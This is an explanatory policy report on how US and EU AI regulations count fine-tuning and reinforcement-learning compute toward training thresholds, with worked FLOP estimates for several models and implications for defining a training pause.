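# How AI Regulations Count Fine-Tuning and Post-Training Compute, and What That Means for Defining a Pause

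## Training stages, compute thresholds and the laws that use them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify the few models that might cause large-scale harm, and to impose duties on the companies that build them, such as notifying the government, testing the model or publishing a safety plan. The threshold is a number of operations, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

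A compute threshold is also an obvious candidate for defining a training pause. If governments or companies agreed to stop training the most powerful models for a time, they would need a pause definition, meaning a written statement of which training must stop and which may continue. A compute threshold would make that boundary precise. However, developers put a model through one very long training run and then keep training it, and the laws written so far differ on how the later training counts.

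### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly giving it data and adjusting the weights to improve its output.

Pre-training is the first large training run. The model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly text from the internet, books and computer code, and learns to predict the next one. This gives the model its general abilities, but it is not yet very good at following instructions.

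In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the trained weights using additional data. There is usually far less of this data, and it is more carefully chosen, such as questions paired with good answers, or medical records for a model that hospitals will use. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model without example answers to copy. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a mathematics problem or a programming job. A program, another model or a person scores the rollouts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

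All training after pre-training is called post-training, though some laws call all of it "fine-tuning". The order above is typical but not required. A developer can alternate between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, release the model, and train the same weights again months later. Another company can also continue training a published model. In each case, the base model is the one the new training starts from.

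### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs never hold the top speed, so they would need more time or more chips.

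For pre-training there is a shortcut that needs no data about chips at all:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes roughly four more. (Some models switch on only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only the active ones count.)

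For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a model ten times as large trained on 17 trillion tokens, it gives about 10^26 FLOP.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods rarely agree exactly. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists, but this worries them fairly little because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. At that pace, an error of 30 percent equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size matters little when deciding where to set a threshold, but it matters more to a company whose estimate falls close to one. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines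 on the AI Act include an annex on training compute for this sort of question.

The formula also covers pre-training only. Reinforcement learning needs a longer calculation, since producing the rollouts takes operations too.

### Why compute became the trigger

The argument for using compute thresholds rests mostly on two properties of compute. The first is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the compute used in a training run to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Lower loss tends to mean a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues aims its developer never intended.

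The other is timing, since a developer knows the size of the model and the dataset before the run begins and can estimate the compute in advance. Companies already do this because a large run costs millions of dollars and they have to book the chips. Test scores, by contrast, aren't available until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler point out that an early estimate lets developers take precautions early, such as tightening security before there are any valuable weights to steal.

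They list further advantages of measuring compute. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, whereas lowering a benchmark score need not reduce real ability much. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold keeps small firms and universities out of scope. They estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures cover only the final large run, exclude staff and failed experiments, and assume a low rental price.

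Still, compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could go out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler disagree with her about how useful the thresholds are, but they too call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler also raised the possibility that pre-training would matter less to a model's final capabilities, which would make a measure based on pre-training somewhat less informative.

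They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter. It flags models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations then determine which safeguards each model needs. They add that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A pause defined by compute alone would fit poorly with this principle, because it would use a first filter to impose one of the heaviest duties, an order to stop training.

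### Four instruments and their numbers

The four instruments that matter most for the question of later training are a presidential order, two Californian bills and a European regulation. New York's RAISE Act also uses compute, and an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* sets out the duties in the two Californian bills side by side.

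| Instrument | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | 10^26 operations | The developer notifies the federal government of training under way or planned, reports how it protects the weights, and shares the results of adversarial testing | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations, plus a cost test | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown, all before training starts; yearly outside audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
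| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | Transparency report before release; reports of critical safety incidents; for developers with revenue above $500 million, also a yearly safety framework | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk; the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
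| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model; the provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |

Only SB 53 and the AI Act bind anyone today. None of the four prohibits training above its compute threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on paperwork, testing and security duties.

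The two Californian bills differ in when their duties start, which affects how developers count compute. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before a covered model's first training run, so developers would have had to estimate the compute. SB 53 focuses mainly on release, when developers can add up the compute they used. A pause has to apply before training, as SB 1047 would have, because finding out afterwards that a run was prohibited is too late to prevent it.

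The EU has two thresholds because its law has two tiers. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is a rule of thumb for what counts as a general-purpose model. In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission says this is roughly the compute needed to train a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset. That is consistent with the formula, by which 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens. A model above the threshold may still be too specialised to qualify, and one below it may qualify if it is general enough.

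The upper threshold, 10^25, creates a legal presumption. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that the model will reach it. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the stricter duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact are on a par with those of the leading models.

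SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, and to restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### The EU's review of 10^25

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones. With compute growing fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months, so a threshold that only the leading models exceeded in 2023 was bound to cover many more soon after.

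Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The Commission can do this by delegated act, using a power the Act already gives it, without new legislation.

Pressure to use the power dates from at least the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. In October its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on general-purpose models. Their subjects include the compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities,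 categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

In February 2026 the review was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to any change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

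Later documents focus on other matters. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission's first formal review under Article 112 of the Act, published on 22 May 2026, dealt with the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes its main effects as later dates for high-risk systems, some new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts met in Brussels on 23 November to plan its first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the topics as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and does not mention the threshold. So in late November 2026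 the threshold still appears to be 10^25, and the review of it appears to be neither finished nor abandoned.

It is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same compute now produces a more capable model. Evidence that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would the growing number of small firms that can afford to cross it.

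### Training a model that is already trained

Changing a compute threshold doesn't settle which compute counts towards it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds the threshold if the law adds the two together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counts each run separately. A law could also set a separate threshold for later training, either a fixed number or a fraction of the compute used to train the base model. If a second company does the reinforcement learning, someone must also decide whether the first company's 8 × 10^25 FLOP counts towards the second company's total.

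Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. They gave three reasons: the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually used only about 1 percent as much compute, and measuring every version would be a great burden because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The concern about burden still applies to the many small adaptations, but the point about size is weaker now because developers have since moved much more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

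Even in 2024, when post-training used relatively little compute, it could greatly improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can have as much effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A pause that stopped only new pre-training could therefore let much progress continue, while one that counted every later adjustment might stop a hospital's fine-tuning along with frontier development. The outcome depends on how the pause definition adds up compute when a developer further trains an existing model, which current laws handle in different ways.

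## How much compute post-training uses and how it is calculated

The formula for pre-training compute is short because every token is processed the same way. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the text the model learns from and to score it, and developers often discard some of that text before updating the weights. Two companies that ran identical training could therefore report quite different totals in good faith if one counted all of this compute and the other counted only the compute for updating the weights.

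Compute for fine-tuning on finished examples is simpler to calculate, since the pre-training formula still works if you count the fine-tuning tokens instead. The result is usually tiny. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, on about 800,000 samples in two passes. If the average sample had 8,000 tokens, as the research organisation Epoch AI assumed, this took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in pre-training.

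### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model has P active parameters (the N of the earlier formula). A step begins with a batch of problems, and the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. Writing each token of a rollout takes about 2P operations, two per active parameter. Text that the model only reads, such as the problem or the error messages from a program it has run, takes about the same number of operations per token.

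The compute used for scoring depends on the scorer. A program that checks a final answer adds almost none. If another model grades the rollout, reading it takes two operations per token for each of the grading model's parameters. A grader that writes out its reasoning or investigates with tools uses more compute, because it also generates tokens.

Some developers also run a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The training software compares the two and penalises large drift from the copy. Running the copy adds another 2P for each token it reads.

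Finally, the training software updates the weights. This takes about 6P operations per token, as in pre-training, but only for the tokens the developer keeps. In a common method, the software compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. Developers often drop such groups, but only after using compute to generate them.

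Added together, the parts give:

C ≈ 2P × (tokens generated) + 2P × (tokens the reference model reads) + scoring + 6P × (tokens kept)

This approximation tends to be too low for long rollouts, because the model attends to everything it has written so far, and that work grows with the length of the text. For DeepSeek's design, Epoch AI estimated that generation takes 4P per token instead of 2P, at an average length of only 4,000 tokens. Interrupting rollouts also adds compute. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large models, describes a system that stops unfinished rollouts when a batch is full and resumes them after the weights have changed. The model then has to process the earlier part of each resumed rollout again.

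### What the definition does to the total

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which uses 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, discards half and trains on the rest.

| What counts as reinforcement-learning compute | FLOP | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates on the 2.5 trillion tokens kept | 4.5 × 10^23 | 25% |
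| The same, plus generating all 5 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^23 | 42% |
| The same, plus a reference model reading the kept tokens | 9.0 × 10^23 | 50% |
| The same, plus a grader of equal size reading every rollout | 1.2 × 10^24 | 67% |

The training is the same in every row. If the developer had been more selective and generated 10 trillion tokens to keep the same 2.5 trillion, the first row would still be 25 percent, but the second would rise to 58 percent. Counting only weight updates therefore leaves out the compute used to search for good rollouts, which can be most of the total.

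For a model near a threshold, the choice of which operations to count can decide whether it crosses. With the same proportions and a pre-training run of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model's total would be 9.4 × 10^24 if only weight updates counted, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 1.06 × 10^25 if generation counted too. The EU guidelines limit this choice somewhat by listing the operations that count.

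### The case of DeepSeek-R1

Few developers publish enough information to use the formula. DeepSeek published more than most about R1, released in January 2025, but estimates of its post-training compute still differ widely.

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the compute used in the first phase of reinforcement learning from the number of steps, the number of rollouts per step and their length. He got about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or around 20 percent of pre-training compute. DeepSeek had not stated the number of rollouts per step, so he took it from one of the company's earlier papers and called it his largest source of uncertainty.

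The hardware hours imply a much lower figure. According to *DeepSeek R1*, a third-party summary of the model's training, that first phase took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Even at the full speed Erdil assumed for those chips, that would yield only about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than his estimate. Real training runs reach a fraction of full speed. At the 23 percent he calculated for V3's pre-training, the phase would have used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 percent of pre-training compute.

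The summary lists another 46,000 hours for producing fine-tuning data and for the final R1 training. The total is then 147,000 hours, or 5 to 6 percent of the about 2.66 million hours used for pre-training. If the hours are right, the 20 percent figure that Epoch AI later used as a reference point for other models was several times too high, most likely because of the borrowed batch size.

### OpenAI, xAI and the growth since 2024

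Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. This began to change around September 2024 because new reinforcement-learning methods made additional post-training worthwhile. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage but that they were working to increase spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Epoch AI calculated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 FLOP.

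OpenAI said that o3, its second major reasoning model, used ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI reasonably takes this to mean reasoning training alone, because the same chart shows an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute solving about a quarter of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A model with so little compute in total, including pre-training, could hardly have done that. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1's reasoning training used, so the amount for o3 is also unknown. If the two models had the same base model, o3's reinforcement learning would equal 50 percent of its pre-training compute if o1's equalled 5 percent, but only 5 percent if o1's equalled half a percent.

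The two may well have shared a base model. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so that for 18 months all the gains in its flagship models came from post-training. Epoch AI also describes GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor, and says that o1 improved sharply in mathematics and science without much more training compute.

Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less total training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch illustrates this with a hypothetical in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve equal performance on a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train. Post-training spending would stay the same but rise from 1 percent of pre-training spending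 to 10 percent. Under a rule that measures later training as a fraction of the base model's compute, this would count as a tenfold increase.

These dollar figures are rough, and Epoch AI says the saving varies with the benchmark. OpenAI has not published its actual split between pre-training and post-training. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI gives a training cost of about $500 million but does not divide it between the stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, puts the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost and credits a larger compute budget for reasoning scores comparable to GPT-5's.

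Some good reasoning models need little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP for it, under 1 percent of the compute used to train its original base model, and that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01 percent. Both had first been trained on worked solutions generated by stronger reasoning models, R1 for Nvidia and o3-mini for Microsoft. Much of the compute-intensive exploration had therefore already happened in other developers' training runs, and neither Nvidia's nor Microsoft's total would include it.

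### Figures from 2026, and why dollars mislead

In a 2026 blog post, *Post-Training Is the Moat*, the marketing agency Digital Applied claims that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at frontier laboratories. Its clearest example is Cursor's programming model, Composer 1.5, which reportedly used more compute in reinforcement learning than was used to pre-train its base model. This shows that post-training can exceed pre-training, but it is weak evidence about the largest developers, because a company that specialises a model for one job has good reason to use a lot of compute on that job.

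Xiaomi's report gives enough detail to estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each reinforcement-learning step trained on between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens, and the report's timeline of failures covers 30 steps. If those 30 steps were the whole run, it trained on roughly 100 billion tokens. Generation and weight updates together would have used 3 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than half a percent of pre-training compute. Even if discarded rollouts, graders and very long texts tripled that figure, it would stay under 2 percent.

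Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning. The company does not give a price for pre-training, but it would have cost about $17 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and H800 chips running at a quarter of their top speed. By that estimate, reinforcement learning cost around 15 percent as much as pre-training, even though it used perhaps a hundredth as much computation.

Inefficient use of chips helps explain the gap. A model writes its rollouts one token at a time, and chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, their main text assumes 5 to 20 percent and their appendix 1 to 10 percent, which suggests how little people outside the companies know. Xiaomi's own breakdown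 fits the pattern, with generating rollouts taking 43.8 percent of the money and weight updates 43.5 percent, although generation needs only a third as many operations per token. Grading took the remaining 12.7 percent.

Reinforcement learning's share of a company's training budget could therefore be several times its share of the training FLOP. Knowing that a company spends half its training budget on reinforcement learning is little help in judging where it stands under a law that counts operations. Training budgets also leave out most of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models account for much of the rest.

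### The case for leaving post-training out

When Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, they were thinking mostly of fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. They estimated that this later training usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model that used twice as much compute in post-training as in pre-training. At 1 percent, including post-training would change the total by less than the ordinary error in estimating pre-training compute.

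Their point about scaling laws was an objection in principle. Without a scaling law for fine-tuning like the one for pre-training, nobody could say how much capability a given amount of fine-tuning compute would add, or what the sum of pre-training and fine-tuning compute would measure.

Heim and Koessler wanted to keep the threshold a simple number, but have regulators account for post-training when setting it. Regulators would look at finished products such as ChatGPT, and the suggested safety margin for future improvements in post-training was about a factor of ten. Developers would test the improved model and retest it periodically. Heim and Koessler thought post-training was unlikely to lift a model to the level of one with orders of magnitude more pre-training.

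### The 15 percent proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, worried about a developer whose model is just below a compute threshold. Training a larger model from scratch would subject the developer to the law, but it could instead continue training the existing model on general data and call this fine-tuning. If the law ignored fine-tuning, the developer would get much the same capabilities without the legal duties.

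But they did not want to count every operation either, so they proposed counting fine-tuning towards the American threshold of 10^26 operations only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one round or in total over several. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of pre-training compute, and regulators could not follow all of the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models already on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

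The paper's summary states that fine-tuning improves performance by about 2 percent, a statistically significant amount, once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute. This sounds like the result of an experiment in which someone fine-tuned models by different amounts and measured the gain. It is actually a short calculation in a footnote, based on a 2022 study of pre-training known as the Chinchilla paper. Pistillo and Villalobos took from that study a typical random variation in loss of about 1 percent, and reasoned that a fall of 2 percent would be needed to be 95 percent sure of a real improvement. They then assumed that loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, and solved for the compute:

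0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

In other words, 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15.

Using this as a boundary for post-training has several problems. The Chinchilla relationship describes pre-training in which developers enlarge the model and the dataset together, whereas fine-tuning leaves the model the same size. The Chinchilla formula also includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the power law applies only to the loss above that minimum. The footnote applies it to the whole loss, so its figure of 14.4 percent is considerably lower than the extra compute needed for a 2 percent fall in loss.

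Pistillo and Villalobos treat a detectable change in loss as the point at which a model gains new general capabilities, but a statistical test only shows that the loss has probably changed. Their own examples suggest that abilities can change much sooner. They plot three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10 percent of the original compute, and describe the effect on capabilities as potentially significant, especially in narrow tasks. They also cite a method that greatly improved results with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

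One of their examples doesn't follow from the rule. They write that the 15 percent test would make models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations subject to the American threshold. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, more than five times its original training compute. They appear to have used 15 percent of the threshold instead of 15 percent of the model's compute, and they base their claim that fewer than ten developers would be affected on this figure.

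A minimum size is still useful despite these objections, because it would spare regulators from tracking thousands of minor adaptations. But there is little basis for using this particular number to mark when post-training starts to matter.

### What the growth of reinforcement learning has changed

Both papers assume that post-training is small, which is no longer safe to assume for a frontier developer. How large it has become is much less certain. In the best-documented cases, it was roughly 5 percent for R1 and probably under 2 percent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, measured in hours or operations. DeepSeek's own figure for V3.2 is over 10 percent by cost, and the evidence for claims of parity with pre-training is weaker. A rule written today has to work both for models with little post-training and for models with a lot.

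Pistillo and Villalobos separated ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining based on the belief that fine-tuning merely adjusts abilities a model already has. That belief has held up less well. During reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on a test of long programming tasks rose from 58.4 to 72.6. If the estimate above is right, this training used far less than 15 percent of the model's pre-training compute, so the proposal would count none of it.

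Heim and Koessler's objection about scaling laws has held up better. OpenAI and DeepSeek have published curves in which scores rise fairly steadily each time reinforcement learning compute is multiplied, but in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no rigorous study comparable to those for pre-training. The limited evidence suggests that reinforcement learning compute and pre-training compute behave very differently. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from letting the finished model think longer. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. Ord argues that such increases were possible only because companies had started from almost nothing.

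*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an operation in reinforcement learning on long pass-or-fail tasks yields about a millionth as much information as one in pre-training. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, while in one of these tasks it may write a million tokens and learn only whether it passed. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the early gains from reinforcement learning matched those from about ten times as much pre-training. Adding the two kinds of compute therefore gives a precise count of operations but a poor measure of capability, and leaving out reinforcement learning hides some of the largest recent improvements.

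Measuring large-scale post-training is also more practical than Heim and Koessler feared. A company that runs reinforcement learning on thousands of chips has to track its tokens and spending anyway, and Xiaomi has published both. Small adaptations remain hard to track, but they are the least likely to add much compute.

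## The 2023 US executive order: a threshold without a rule for later training

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, most developers still used little compute after pre-training. The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether later training counts towards it. The Commerce Department then wrote two rules that used the same threshold but treated later training differently.

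### Two readings of "trained using"

Section 4.2 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

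The Secretary was to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until then, reporting was required for any model "trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023).

One reading is that "trained" refers only to the original run that produced the model. The definition of a dual-use foundation model gives this some support because it describes pre-training. It covers a model that is trained on broad data and "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns from the data without human labels.

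The other reading counts all training to date. The threshold applies to a model, and every operation that adjusted the weights helped produce it. The order also required information "on an ongoing basis" about current or planned training, which would be odd if only the first run mattered. In the earlier example of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, only this reading puts the model above the threshold.

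The second reading fits the words somewhat better, but the order doesn't settle the matter. It defines "floating-point operation" and "testbed" but not "training". A nearby provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies uses "training run" to mean training a large model with dangerous potential, but it doesn't specify whether fine-tuning the model afterwards is part of the same run.

Counting all of a model's training can exclude it from the order. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then continues with 2 × 10^23 on protein sequences. The second run alone exceeds the lower threshold and uses almost entirely biological data. But it makes up less than half a percent of the total training, so if both runs count, the model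 is not one trained primarily on biological data.

Both readings leave unclear what happens when a second company fine-tunes a model that already exceeds 10^26. The new version has the same large training run in its history, so even a tiny adjustment could arguably make the second company the developer of a reportable model. Pistillo and Villalobos offered their 15 percent proposal because the order did not address fine-tuning.

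### From a model to a training run

The Commerce Department began collecting information in January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a regulation in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting regular. A company would have to notify the department if it was conducting "any AI model training run" that used more than 10^26 operations, or planned to conduct one within six months.

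This changed the unit from a model to a training run. Commerce also defined training, or a training run, which the order had not done, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its examples include unsupervised learning in pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback in fine-tuning. The list is open-ended, so reinforcement learning scored by a program would also qualify.

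Post-training therefore counts under the proposal, but the proposal has no rule for adding runs together, so the threshold applies to each run separately. A reinforcement-learning run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would require a notice however small the base model was. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would not have to send a notice, although the model had received 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total.

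A per-run rule has a practical advantage when several companies work on the same model. A company that further trains someone else's model needs only its own records, and the original developer's compute can't make a hospital's small fine-tuning job reportable. But a company could stay below the threshold by splitting one run into several.

The proposal is also less clear than its main provision suggests about the unit to which the threshold applies. Commerce gave "training" and "training run" a single definition and did not specify when a run begins or ends, so a developer that plans pre-training and reinforcement learning as one programme might be conducting one run or two. In the explanatory part of the notice, Commerce sometimes used the order's unit instead, describing the reportable activity as developing "an AI model" above the threshold. However, the provision on runs would have been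 the binding text, and its most natural meaning is that each run is counted separately.

Commerce's only rule for counting operations was that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two, the convention behind the 6ND formula. It did not say whether generating and scoring rollouts counts as part of a run, so two companies could have disagreed about whether the same reinforcement-learning run exceeded 10^26 operations.

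### Quarterly notices and large clusters

Companies would have sent their notices by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have covered runs planned for the next six months, so the April notice would have included runs planned up to 15 October. A company that decided in May to start a large run in June could therefore have started it before its next notice was due on 15 July.

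After receiving a notice, Commerce would send questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of adversarial testing. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to finish an incomplete filing and 7 days to clarify an answer. If it then had no large runs or clusters to report, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data.

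Owning a large computing cluster was a separate trigger. The order set the threshold at a theoretical computing speed of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. Commerce kept the computing speed, raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one place.

A cluster this fast would need about 320,000 of the A100 chips from the earlier example. It would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of full speed. A cluster a tenth of the size could perform as many in four months at full speed without meeting the cluster test, so Commerce still needed the threshold for training runs.

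The cluster test has the advantage of not depending on how anyone classifies the training. A company would have to report the machines whether it used them for pre-training, reinforcement learning or several small runs. But you can know that a cluster exists without knowing how much training any particular model has had.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. It expected the reporting to take about 5,000 hours a year in total across all new respondents.

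### A cumulative count in export controls

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department adopted a different method for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Certain companies from allied countries would be exempt if they met security conditions.

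The bureau clearly counted later training. It defined operations as those used for "pre-training and any subsequent training", gave fine-tuning as an example, and excluded only data collection and curation. The developer in the example above would therefore have needed a licence, although neither run reached the threshold by itself. The bureau also included a short derivation of the 6ND formula.

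The bureau went further for synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished solutions written by a closed model. If training the closed model took 8 × 10^25 operations, the new model's count is at least 1.3 × 10^26. Adding the closed model's training compute addresses the problem with Phi-4-reasoning, whose own total left out the compute behind its training data. But the rule would be hard to apply because a company that buys data from a competitor's model seldom knows how much compute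 went into that model.

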